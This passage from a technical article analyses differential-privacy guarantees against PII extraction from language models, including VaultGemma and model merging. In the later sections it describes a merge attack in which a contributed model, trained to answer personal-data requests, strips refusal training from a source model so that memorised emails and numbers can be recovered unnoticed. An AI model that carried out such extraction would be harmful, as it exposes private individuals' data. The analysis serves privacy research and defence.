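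Liu, Evans and Xiong see this dependence on κ as a reason not to treat differential privacy as protection against extraction. They prove that a strong privacy guarantee does not by itself make text hard to extract. If a model would very probably produce a passage even without a record, limiting that record's influence doesn't prevent the output. They propose instead measuring the expected number of queries an attacker needs. Che and colleagues reply that any such counterexample in their setting must involve a secret whose κ is above the threshold. Both are right, and which result matters more depends on the harm. A publisher has a complaint if a model reproduces its famous book word for word, however predictable the text was. Mirela Tansk's complaint against the clinic is about what its file added, which differential privacy does limit, though she may not care much about the distinction if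 her address is easy to guess.

### Equal guarantees can hide different risks

DP-SGD normally has a δ above zero, and for secrets that are hard to guess, this term can be much larger than the rest of the simple bound. At ε = 2, a δ of 10⁻⁵ raises the limit for nine random digits from 7 in a billion to about 1 in 100,000. The bound must also cover a procedure that publishes everything with probability δ, which DP-SGD does not do.

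Using the trade-off function of the actual noise removes most of this excess. For Gaussian noise, 1 − f(κ) becomes

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and μ measures how far one record can shift the output relative to the noise. If DP-SGD uses the whole dataset in each of T steps, with the noise multiplier σ from the previous section, μ is √T/σ. A procedure with μ = 0.5 satisfies the definition with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point 6.0 standard deviations below the mean. Adding 0.5 moves it to 5.5, where the probability is about 2 in 100 million. That is some 500 times lower than the limit calculated from ε and δ alone.

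The difference can be large in practice too. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that, under a standard analysis of those two numbers, an attacker inferring someone's attribute could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline in the worst case. Using the full trade-off function lowers that limit to 52 points.

Hayes and colleagues showed that two training runs with identical ε and δ can carry different risks. They trained image classifiers with DP-SGD for 100 steps, varying the share of the data in each batch and adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵. The attacker saw every noisy gradient and had to pick the missing training image from ten equally likely candidates. When each batch held about 1% of the data, no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time, and their best attack managed 15%.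 At 99% of the data per batch, the limit was 35% and the attack reached 32%. The limit calculated from ε and δ alone is 98% in both cases. A developer who also publishes the batch size, noise level and number of steps therefore lets others calculate a much tighter limit.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, bound reconstruction error without using ε or δ. They use the batch sampling rates and noise levels to calculate the most information, in bits, that training could reveal about one record. They combine this with an estimate of how unpredictable such records are to get a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction. On four image datasets, the method guaranteed some error even at values of ε above 10. Average error is a natural measure for photographs, since a blurred face may still be recognisable, but it suits identity numbers less well,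 because a number with one wrong digit no longer identifies the person. Bourne and Allison consider bounds on exact or near-exact recovery better for secrets of that kind, which favours 1 − f(κ) for most PII.

### Copies of the same secret

All these limits assume that one record contains the secret. If Mirela Tansk's identity number appears in ten appointment notes, and the privacy unit is a single note, removing one note leaves nine copies. The clinic's guarantee then has to cover ten removals in a row. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, so k removals can change it by e^(kε). This is group privacy. The δ terms grow as well, because each step multiplies those before it:

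δ_k = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 2, ten copies give a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The limit for a random nine-digit number, 10⁻⁹ times this factor, rises from 7 in a billion to about 0.49, before adding the δ term. With an eleventh copy, the sharper bound is about 93%. The min-entropy rule also uses kε in place of ε, so keeping the risk to 1% with ten copies requires about 35.5 bits, more than a random nine-digit number has.

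The δ term makes this worse, because for ten copies at ε = 2 it is about 76 million times the original δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is far above 1 and useless. The Gaussian form is again more informative. Ten copies multiply μ by ten, from 0.5 to 5, which gives a limit of about 16% for the nine-digit number. That is still far too high for an identity number. The clinic could avoid the problem by removing duplicates or by making the patient, rather than the note, the privacy unit.

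### What attacks have recovered from private models

Each of these figures is an upper bound on how well any attack could do against any procedure with the same guarantee. Measured leakage has usually been far lower.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, made the first measurements of PII leakage with and without differential privacy. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. The private models had ε = 8. In the first attack, they generated about 4 million tokens without a prompt and looked for PII from the training data, leaving out anything that the public model also produced. In the second, they masked a person's name in a training sentence and tried to restore it from the words on either side. The third attack was the same except that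 the attacker had a list of 100 candidates, one of them correct. For the large version of GPT-2 on the human rights cases, the results were:

| Measure | No differential privacy | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training PII recovered | 23% | 3% |
| Share of the generated PII that was in the training data | 30% | 3% |
| Masked names restored | 18% | 1% |
| Correct choices from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% |

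If the 100 candidates were equally likely, κ would be 1%, and the theoretical limit at ε = 8 would be 99.97%. The attack reached 8%. A better attack might have done more, but the gap is so wide that the limit is a poor guide to what this attacker could achieve. On the other two datasets, the same attack reached about 4% against the private models.

The PII that leaked fits the theory fairly well. Lukas and colleagues never saw the private models leak an item that occurred only once in the training data. They also recovered no real phone numbers, which have a low κ, from the private model trained on the Enron emails. They did recover email addresses, which have a high κ and often resemble their owners' names. It's hard to say how much of the remaining leakage comes from guessable items and how much from repeated ones.

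Later experiments with newer models broadly agree with the GPT-2 results. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on their hospital discharge summaries, with ε between 2 and 8. They counted every name from the dataset that appeared in the model's completions, even in the wrong place. Differential privacy cut this count by more than 60%, the most of any method they tried, but training was unstable and the results varied a good deal between runs. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also reports that private fine-tuning of GPT-Neo greatly reduced extractable PII, though attacks still produced thousands of names from the Enron emails. Names are a weak test of extraction, because a model can produce common ones without having seen the emails.

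Che and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by planting invented strings in the training data. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m privately at ε from 0.05 to 16, with up to eight copies of each string, and extracted none of the strings. Without differential privacy, a memorisation score that compares models trained with and without a string rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. In a separate test at ε = 4, guessing without the private model reproduced 32.1% of the more predictable strings, but none of the 39 strings unpredictable enough to meet the min-entropy rule for a 10% risk.

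### The same limits after a merge

The proof of the simple bound covers any computation on the source model, including merging it and then prompting the result. So if the merge counts as post-processing, every limit in this section also applies to the merged model. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, an attacker has at most about 7 chances in a billion of extracting a random nine-digit number that occurs in one record.

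Post-processing can still raise an attacker's success with a particular prompt. Che and colleagues prove that it cannot improve the best possible attack, but they also give an example in which it turns a useless prompt into a perfect one. A non-private model outputs a secret only after a hidden trigger phrase, and someone who knows nothing about the training data can alter the model so that it gives the same answer to an ordinary prompt. So if the clinic types "Call Mirela Tansk back on 555-" into its own model and gets nothing useful, it has learned little about what a merged model would answer. If the source model is private, 1 − f(κ) limits the attacker's success with that prompt on both the clinic's model and the merged one.

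The baseline has to include anything the contributed model reveals on its own. If the insurer's model already repeats Mirela Tansk's number from a phone directory, κ is close to 1. If the clinic and the insurer both trained privately on records that contain the secret, the limit uses their combined ε, which was 5 in the previous section's example. For a random nine-digit number that occurs once in each file, the limit is about 150 in a billion, plus the δ terms.

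## Which personal data does a private model's guarantee leave out?

A value of ε means little until the developer states which data it covers and what counts as one record (the privacy unit). The combined ε of 5 for the clinic and the insurer, for example, covered a secret that occurred once in each file. A merged model keeps the source model's guarantee for the same data and privacy unit, so anything the guarantee left out before the merge is still left out afterwards.

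### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

Developers often start from an ordinary base model and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. But Google used DP-SGD throughout pre-training for VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights released in 2025. It was trained on the web pages, code and scientific articles used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

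Each record is a sequence, which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. Google sampled documents into a training mixture, taking some up to seven times, and then packed the text into sequences. Identical sequences count as separate records. If Google sampled a page with Mirela Tansk's identity number seven times, the number could be in seven records, and ε = 2 limits the effect of only one. Group privacy then raises the limit for a random nine-digit number from 7 in a billion to about 0.12%. Google sampled most sources less heavily than this, but other websites may also have copied the page.

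Repeated passes over the same sequence are less of a worry because the ε of 2 already accounts for them. Training drew about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps, which is roughly four draws per sequence for a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee informally. They say the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information. The first claim is reasonable for a random identity number, but it overstates the protection for the guessable email address in the previous section, where ε = 2 allowed an attacker's success rate to rise from 30% to about 90%.

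Sinha and McKenna also say that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever the data map clearly to users. That is hard with web text, because nobody has a list of the pages that mention a given person. But the clinic knows which patient each note belongs to. If it put all of a patient's notes into one sequence, with nobody else's, a guarantee for each sequence would also cover all of that patient's notes together.

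### Details that appear many times

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation on about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original. It found no exact copies, and no near copies with up to 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model it was compared with produced some. With no copies in about a million trials, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. That estimate applies only to text sampled in this way, most of which is likely to be rare.

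In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested text that the guarantee protects much less. They took 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, and left out those with an ambiguous or trivially repetitive continuation. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. One of its completions was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which is hard to explain without memorisation because nobody could work out that random-looking string from the first half.

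These results don't contradict the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues point out. Five copies of a passage turn ε = 2 into ε = 10. If Google's sources held the same five copies and Google sampled each one seven times, there would be 35 copies and an ε of 70, which is too large to limit anything. The real number could be higher or lower, because the Pile is not VaultGemma's training set.

The two tests are harder to reconcile with each other. If one in 1,000 of Google's samples had been like the passages from the Pile, a success rate of 7.6% would have produced about 76 exact copies, but Google found none. Either such passages were far rarer in its sample, or the tests differed in some other way.

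The comparison with Gemma 2 2B also doesn't isolate the effect of DP-SGD. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but its developer trained it on different data. VaultGemma is also less capable, which could by itself make it worse at completing passages.

Diwan and colleagues then asked VaultGemma for personal details directly, with prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is". For 2 of 200 queries, they were able to use a web search to match details in the answer to a real person. One answer gave a full name, the right employer and an email address that exists.

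This is weak evidence of memorisation, because finding a person through a web search doesn't show that VaultGemma trained on a page about them. A common first name, a common surname and a large employer will quite often match a real person. The model can then guess the email address, as Luo and colleagues found even for people who were not in the training data. The 1% rate doesn't mean much either. Six templates and ten first names allow only 60 different prompts, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt would give the same answer. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not calibrated evidence. A better test would be to run the same prompts on a model trained without the relevant pages, which would measure the baseline κ.

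In practice, DP-SGD can stop a model from reproducing personal details that are repeated in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the details that occurred ten times and all of those that occurred 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 for each example, four models reproduced none of them in 9,600 attempts. For a detail with 50 copies, the formal ε would be 250, which is too weak a guarantee to explain this result.

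Part of the explanation may be that the private models learned less of everything. Llama's accuracy on a three-way reasoning test fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would give 33%. Gemma 2 2B's result is more convincing, because its accuracy fell only from 87% to 74% and it still leaked nothing. The clinic might reasonably hope for similar results, but a stronger attack could extract personal data, and no theorem would limit how much.

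### Personal data in the base model

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes an ordinary base model with DP-SGD. The resulting ε covers only the appointment notes. If the base model memorised Mirela Tansk's number from a web page, private fine-tuning does not erase it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues give this as a reason to make pre-training private too, and warn that calling such a fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security.

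*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this earlier memorisation survives private fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models usually still reproduced more than 460 passages memorised in pre-training. Prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs to the network's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, reduced the number most, to about 430.

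Merging keeps the base model at full strength, because the merging weights scale only the changes from fine-tuning. The clinic could cut its merging weight from 0.8 to 0.1 and shrink its own contribution by a factor of eight, but everything the base model had stored would still be there. (The changes could make some of it easier or harder to extract.)

The clinic's guarantee is formally correct, because the base model was fixed without reference to the clinic's notes. But Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question whether training on large web-scraped datasets should count as preserving differential privacy. They warn that advertising the resulting models as "private" could erode public trust in the definition. Their case is strong for PII. The Enron emails, for example, are public and appear in widely used training data, but most of the people who wrote them never chose to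 publish them.

The choice of base model may also affect how much the private records leak. Marek and colleagues' main experiment used nine base models, most trained on the Pile, and six fine-tuning datasets. Four datasets resembled the pre-training data: books from the Pile, and books, computer code and Enron emails held out from it. The other two, chat dialogues with summaries and German Wikipedia articles, differed from it. The privacy unit was a chunk of 256 tokens.

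They fine-tuned the models in four ways and measured leakage mainly by membership inference. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack compares the target model with a reference model. A strong attacker has a reference model trained the same way on another part of the private dataset, while a weaker attacker has only the public base model. The table gives the average scores for Pythia-1B, where ε = ∞ means no differential privacy.

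| Attacker's reference | Fine-tuning data | ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly trained model | Like the pre-training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Similarly trained model | Unlike it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Public base model | Like the pre-training data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Public base model | Unlike it | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data resembling the pre-training data leak more at the same ε. Actual overlap made little difference. At ε = 8, the strong attack scored 0.76 on books from the Pile and 0.77 on the held-out books. Checking for exact duplicates between a clinic's notes and the pre-training data therefore wouldn't be enough.

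The effect looks more like a tendency than a rule. At ε = 8, the gap was large for prefix tuning (0.90 against 0.63) but reversed when only the last layer was trained (0.70 against 0.87). It also reversed slightly in the averages for another base model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. The formal guarantee still holds, and at ε = 8 it permits scores close to 1.

The measured scores at ε = 0.1, 0.64 and 0.61, are more puzzling because they are well above the limit for a single record. With a negligible δ, that limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same expression that gave 3/4 for randomised response, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 0.525. Something besides the influence of single records must therefore be raising the scores. The attack may be detecting documents, since chunks of the same document count as separate records. The reference model's own training data may also affect the comparison. Either way, these scores are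 weak support for Marek and colleagues' advice to keep ε below about 0.1.

They also tested canaries, which are artificial strings planted in the training data. They put a ten-token string at the start of 1% of the examples and ranked each string against 256 alternatives by the model's loss. This ranking gives a score called exposure, which is about 8 bits if the planted string comes first and averages 1.44 if the ranking is random. Without differential privacy, the average exposure for strings of random tokens was about 6 with full fine-tuning and about 3 with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. At ε = 8, exposure was close to chance for every method.

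Most results at ε = 0.1 were near chance too, but full fine-tuning on data like the pre-training data gave an average exposure of 3.7, or a rank of about 19 out of 256. It is odd for a stricter guarantee to come with more exposure. Part of the reason may be that the planted strings in each dataset all drew on the same ten tokens, so the model could learn those tokens from many records. Exposure measures only how highly a string ranks, so an attacker with no list of candidates would still have to get the model to write it.

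### Data from a later or earlier stage

Private pre-training doesn't protect data used in later training. If a clinic fine-tunes VaultGemma on its patients' notes without DP-SGD, the patients get no privacy guarantee. The guarantee for the web sequences used in pre-training still holds, because fine-tuning is post-processing with respect to those sequences.

Noor and colleagues also tested VaultGemma. Without DP-SGD, it leaked planted details as the other models did, but only after more repetitions. It reproduced none of the details that occurred up to ten times, 6.3% of those that occurred 20 times and 45.8% of those that occurred 50 times. With different training settings that they chose for task performance, it reproduced 4.4% of the details that occurred once and 95.8% of those that occurred ten times.

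DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, and clipping alone is no substitute for doing both. When Noor and colleagues only clipped the gradients, VaultGemma still reproduced 45% of the details with 50 copies. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the figure from 62% to 83%.

If the clinic does use DP-SGD, at ε = 3 for each note, both stages have a guarantee, but the first is per web sequence and the second is per note. For a phone number that appears in one web sequence and three notes, the total ε is 2 + 3 × 3 = 11.

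The guarantee can also leave out data used at earlier stages. VaultGemma uses a tokeniser, the component that divides text into tokens, that Google had built for an earlier model without differential privacy. VaultGemma's ε therefore doesn't cover the text used to build the tokeniser. The risk to phone numbers is probably negligible, because this tokeniser splits numbers into single digits and so can't store a whole phone number as one token.

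### Facts in other people's records

Even a guarantee for each patient would leave out personal data that appears in other patients' records. Suppose Mirela Tansk's husband, mother and sister are also patients, and each has given her phone number as an emergency contact. Removing all of her notes would still leave three copies of the number in theirs. To cover the number, the clinic would have to treat the whole family as one unit or remove contact details before training.

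A model can let people infer personal facts that never appear in its training data. If dozens of notes show that workers at a local battery factory have high levels of lead in their blood, the model may learn the connection. Anyone who knows that Mirela Tansk works there can then infer that she probably does too, even if she has never visited the clinic. Differential privacy permits this inference because the other patients' records raised the baseline κ.

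A merge can combine the two halves of such an inference. If the insurer's model has learned where she works from customer files, and the clinic's model has learned about the factory, the merged model may be able to answer a question about her health that neither model could answer alone, even though the clinic's guarantee still holds in full.

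## What have experiments on extraction through merging found?

The limits in the previous sections apply only if the source model has a privacy guarantee. The two main experiments on extracting personal data through a merge, both published in 2025, used source models without one. Both found that a merged model can reveal far more than its source did in reply to the same questions. However, they made different assumptions about the attacker, and their headline percentages can't be compared directly.

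The attack works in much the same way in both experiments. The attacker trains the contributed model to answer requests for personal data. The merged model inherits some of this tendency, so it is less likely to refuse such requests. It also keeps enough of the source model's weights to reproduce text that the source model memorised. The contributed model doesn't need to contain any of that text.

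### Sources trained to refuse

Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows a person's name and can only query the merged model. Each experiment used 200 pairs of names and email addresses, either from the Enron emails or invented. The five main source models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. To make sure each model memorised the addresses, the researchers first trained it on them for eight passes, in text that closely resembled the attacker's later questions. They then trained it to refuse, using either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or KTO, a similar method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Finally, they merged it with the contributed model, which always had the smaller merging weight.

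Before merging, the source models gave the exact addresses of between 0 and 3.5% of the people. The table shows the results after merging by spherical interpolation.

| Source model | Enron, DPO | Enron, KTO | Invented, DPO | Invented, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 76% | 70% | 17.5% | 27% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 76% | 65% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 76% | 41.5% | 59% | 34% |
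| Gemma 2 9B | 76% | 54% | 12.5% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 70% | 88.5% | 68% |

Adding the weighted changes, as in the first section's formula, mostly gave similar results. Across both merging methods, recovery rates ranged from 41.5% to 76% for the Enron addresses and from 12.5% to 88.5% for the invented ones.

The Enron figures deserve some caution. Of the ten results with DPO, eight are exactly 76%, or 152 addresses out of 200, and the other two are 75.5%. Five different models would not normally agree so closely, and Lu and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps 48 of the addresses could never count as matches, in which case these merges recovered nearly everything that the test could detect. The paper's text also mentions a score above 88% for KTO on the Enron data, but the highest KTO result for that data in its table is 70%.

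The invented addresses are better evidence than the real ones. Real addresses are often guessable, and the Enron emails may have been in the base models' pre-training data. Each invented address included a random number, usually of four to six digits. Guessing alone would probably get none of the 200 right, but even the weakest merge recovered 25.

A further experiment showed that the data came from the source model. The attacker prepared the contributed model without knowing whose details the source model had memorised, and the contributed model's training data included none of those details. After a merge with Llama 2, the attacker still recovered 70.5% of the invented street addresses, 52.5% of the phone numbers and 56.5% of the Bitcoin addresses, which are random strings of about 34 characters.

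The experiments don't show how much each source would have disclosed before its refusal training, so we can't tell what share of the stored addresses the merge released. They also don't include a merge with only a harmless model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that careless merging, or even harmless fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safety training, so an honest insurer's model might have released some of the addresses too.

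The researchers deliberately made the source models memorise the data, so the percentages are not estimates of what a typical merge would leak. A clinic's model that had seen a phone number once, in an appointment note, would probably leak much less.

### Sources that already leaked

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied a less organised kind of merge, in which the attacker uploads a model to a public site and the owner of a private model downloads it, merges the two and offers the result as a chatbot. The attacker again sees only the chatbot's text, but needs to know much more about the data. The researchers split each dataset in half, trained the private model on one half and let the attacker use the other. The attacker also knew the text around each personal detail they were trying to extract. In the clinic's case, the attacker would have half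 of the appointment notes and a redacted copy of the rest.

They tested four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights each on Enron emails, European human rights cases and AI4Privacy, a collection of texts with labelled personal details. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they didn't add refusal training to the source model.

| Query | Source alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own instruction | 3.3% | 27.4% |
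| A simpler request for the missing detail | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| The text before the missing detail | 17.4% | 10.9% |

The eightfold increase in the first row overstates how much merging added to the leakage, because the source model already leaked 17.4% to anyone who gave it the preceding text and let it continue. It scored only 3.3% on the study's own instruction largely because nobody had trained it to follow that instruction. It is fairer to compare the best of the three attacks before and after the merge, which shows a rise from 17.4% to 27.4%. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the best attack recovered an average of 10.1% before merging and 15.0% after.

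The abstract gives a different figure, an average rise in PII leakage of 3.9%. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, and it doesn't obviously follow from their main results. Across the twelve combinations, recovery rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points with the study's own instruction and 1.4 with the simpler request, but fell by 4.4 with the preceding text. These three changes average to a rise of 3.2 points. The abstract's figure is closer to this average than to any of the three changes, so it probably also combines attacks that became stronger with one that became weaker. If so, it understates the danger from an attacker who can choose the best method.

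Guo and colleagues included the control that the other study lacked, merging the same sources with harmless models specialised in mathematics, medicine or programming. For Llama 3.2 on the Enron emails, recovery with their own instruction fell from 3.3% to 3.0%. In eleven of the twelve combinations it stayed the same or fell, and in the other it rose by 0.3 points. The large increase therefore came from how the attacker had trained the contributed model, not from merging alone. However, the control used only an instruction that the harmless models had never learned to follow, so it can't rule out that a harmless merge makes some other query more effective.

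It's also unclear how much of the 27.4% is extraction. The study's definition of PII includes dates, places and nationalities as well as names and contact details, and the text around a missing place name often gives it away. Location was the easiest type to recover from both the Enron emails and the court cases. The contributed model had also learned from the other half of the same dataset, where many of the same people and places may occur. This could help a merged model guess better without drawing on what the source had memorized. The researchers could have measured this effect by testing the merged model on similar records that neither party had trained on, but they report no such test.

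The results for membership inference are easier to interpret. When asked directly whether a text had been in their training data, the source models scored 0.50 on average, no better than chance. After merging, the average was 0.67. A conventional attack, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token, scored 0.76 both before and after the merge. The source models already contained the information, and merging made some of it available to an attacker who could see only the model's text output.

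An owner who checks only the merged model's task performance probably won't notice the attack. In one version, the contributed model was also a competent specialist. Merges with it gave Llama 3.2 average scores of 44.8% in mathematics, 44.7% in programming and 48.3% in medicine, compared with 50.3%, 43.1% and 49.0% for merges with harmless specialists. With the study's own instruction, 15.4% of personal details could be recovered from the merges with the attack model, compared with 2.7% from the harmless merges.

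### More influence, less memory

An attacker might expect to do better if the contributed model has a larger share of the merge. This does weaken refusals further, but it also leaves a smaller share for the source, whose weights hold the data. The attack succeeds only if the merged model answers and the answer is right:

success = Pr(answers) × Pr(right, given an answer)

Suppose that, with a small share for the contributed model, the merged model answers 40% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 36% of the time. If a medium share changes these figures to 80% and 80%, success rises to 64%. If a large share makes the model answer every time but get only half the answers right, success falls to 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

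Lu and colleagues found this pattern for some kinds of data when they merged Qwen1.5 14B, testing three shares for the contributed model, all below one half.

| Invented detail | Smallest share | Middle share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street address | 47.5% | 65% | 55% |
| Email address | 35% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Social security number | 35.5% | 36% | 35% |
| Phone number | 17% | 17% | 8.5% |
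| Bitcoin address | 33.5% | 16.5% | 2% |

Recovery of street and email addresses rose and then fell, while recovery of Bitcoin addresses fell throughout. When the contributed model had a large share in the merge, the merged model often produced made-up details.

Long random strings become especially hard to recover as a model's memory of them weakens, because a single wrong character spoils an exact match. If a model gets each character right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it reproduces a 34-character string about 35% of the time. At 89% per character, it does so only 2% of the time. The same drop in accuracy reduces the success rate for a four-digit number much less, from 89% to 63%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because phone numbers have only one more digit than social security numbers, yet their recovery halved at the largest share while recovery of social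 security numbers hardly changed.

There is also no single share for the contributed model above which the data are safe. In separate merges with Llama 2, Lu and colleagues gave the contributed model a larger share than any in the table and still recovered between 24% and 65% of email addresses, depending on the contributed model.

Guo and colleagues tested PII extraction only with equal merging weights, but their results also suggest some loss of memorization. Average recovery from the preceding text fell from 9.8% to 5.4%. This attack doesn't depend on the instruction that the contributed model had learned, so the fall roughly indicates how much the source model's memorization had weakened, though the contributed model also changes how the merged model continues a text.

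Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, measured the dilution more directly, without an attacker. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on a different set of news articles, with a third of each set common to all three. Their memorisation score compares how well a model predicts a text with how well the original GPT-2 does. A score of 1 means that both models predict the text equally well, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. Averaging the three models weakened memorisation of the articles that only one of them had seen, on which the average scored about 0.66, but left memorisation of the shared articles almost intact, with a score of 0.24.

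But a score of 0.66 still indicates a lot of memorization. The fine-tuned models scored about 1.5 on articles from another model's set, because fine-tuning had made them worse at predicting text they hadn't seen. Judging by its predictions on held-out text, the merged model would score about 1.3 on unseen articles. Its score on articles used to train just one of the three models was about half that, so those articles still stood out clearly. Zaman and colleagues measured predictions of whole passages, so their results don't show how often an attacker could extract a phone number.

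### The missing test of a private source

Neither attack study tests what the post-processing theorem implies in practice, because neither used a private source. Nobody seems to have published such a test since. Liu and colleagues merged private models in 2026, but measured only how well the merged models performed their tasks. Yin and colleagues worked out privacy guarantees for merged models, but did not try to attack them. Noor and colleagues planted secrets in the training data of private and non-private models and tried to extract them, but did not merge the models.

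A useful test would combine these designs. Researchers would plant invented secrets in a set of records, then fine-tune the same base model on those records with and without DP-SGD. They would merge each source model with a harmless model and, separately, with one trained to answer requests for personal data, then ask every source and merged model the same questions. If they also trained the source models to refuse, they would need to test them before that training to distinguish what the models had memorised from what they would disclose.

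The results would be informative only if the secrets were easy enough to guess. At ε = 2, the guarantee limits an attacker's success rate on four random digits to about 0.07%. If an attacker failed to recover any of 200 such secrets, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and it would take around 4,000 secrets to confirm that the rate was below the limit. If each secret were instead one of 20 equally likely values, the baseline κ would be 5%, and with a negligible δ the guarantee would allow a success rate of up to 37%. With 200 of these secrets, the researchers could see roughly where in that range each merged model fell. A rate clearly above 37% would mean that something had gone wrong, such as an error in the training software or a merge that used the private records again.

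The planted values are random, so the researchers would know κ in advance, and a contributed model trained without the records could not raise it. For real personal details, they would also have to train a source model without the relevant record, merge it in the same way and measure how often the attack still succeeded.

The number of copies would also matter. Repetition greatly increased leakage from the non-private models that Noor and colleagues trained, so a test with a single copy might detect no leakage even from the non-private source, leaving nothing to compare. A test with several copies would show how a private source behaves in practice, but the formal limit would be weaker because of group privacy.

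Exact recovery could also miss a secret that a merge had made more likely but not yet the model's first choice. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) uses a version of the exposure score that ranks the secret among continuations generated by the model itself:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

A secret ranked fourth among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of log₂(1,024) − log₂(4) = 8 bits. If a merge moved it there from 256th place, its exposure would have risen by 6 bits, even though the model's most likely answer was still wrong. A source model and a merged model would generate different candidates, so a fair comparison would need one fixed list for both.

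## What breaks when the source model was never privately trained?

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes its model on the appointment notes without differential privacy, then trains it to refuse requests for phone numbers. Someone who knows the post-processing theorem might still argue that the model is safe to merge:

- Merging is post-processing, because it uses only the models' weights.
- Post-processing cannot increase leakage.
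- The clinic's model leaks almost nothing, because it refuses to give out phone numbers.
- Therefore, the merged model leaks almost nothing.

The conclusion is false, as the merges by Lu and colleagues showed. But each premise sounds reasonable, and the theorem really does cover merging.

### Two meanings of "leakage"

The word "leakage" changes meaning partway through the argument. In the premise about post-processing, it means any information that could be computed from the source model's weights, whereas in the premise about refusal it means what the model outputs when someone queries it. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) similarly distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs.

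No single meaning of "leakage" makes every premise true. If it means leakage from the weights, the clinic has no grounds to think its model leaks almost nothing, because it has only looked at the model's answers. If it means leakage through answers, post-processing can increase it, because a merge works on the weights, which may hold information that never appears in the original model's answers.

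The argument would work for a computation that used only the answers. For example, the insurer could train a new model on transcripts in which the clinic's model refuses to give out phone numbers. The new model could not learn more about the numbers from the transcripts than the transcripts contain.

The post-processing theorem still holds for the clinic's model, but it gives no useful limit on an attacker's success rate. Every training procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1, since no probability exceeds 1. By the theorem, the merged model has the same guarantee, so the attacker's success rate is at most κ + 1, which rules out nothing. The sharper limit from Che and colleagues, 1 − f(κ), is also 1, because with no finite ε, f(κ) is zero for any κ above zero.

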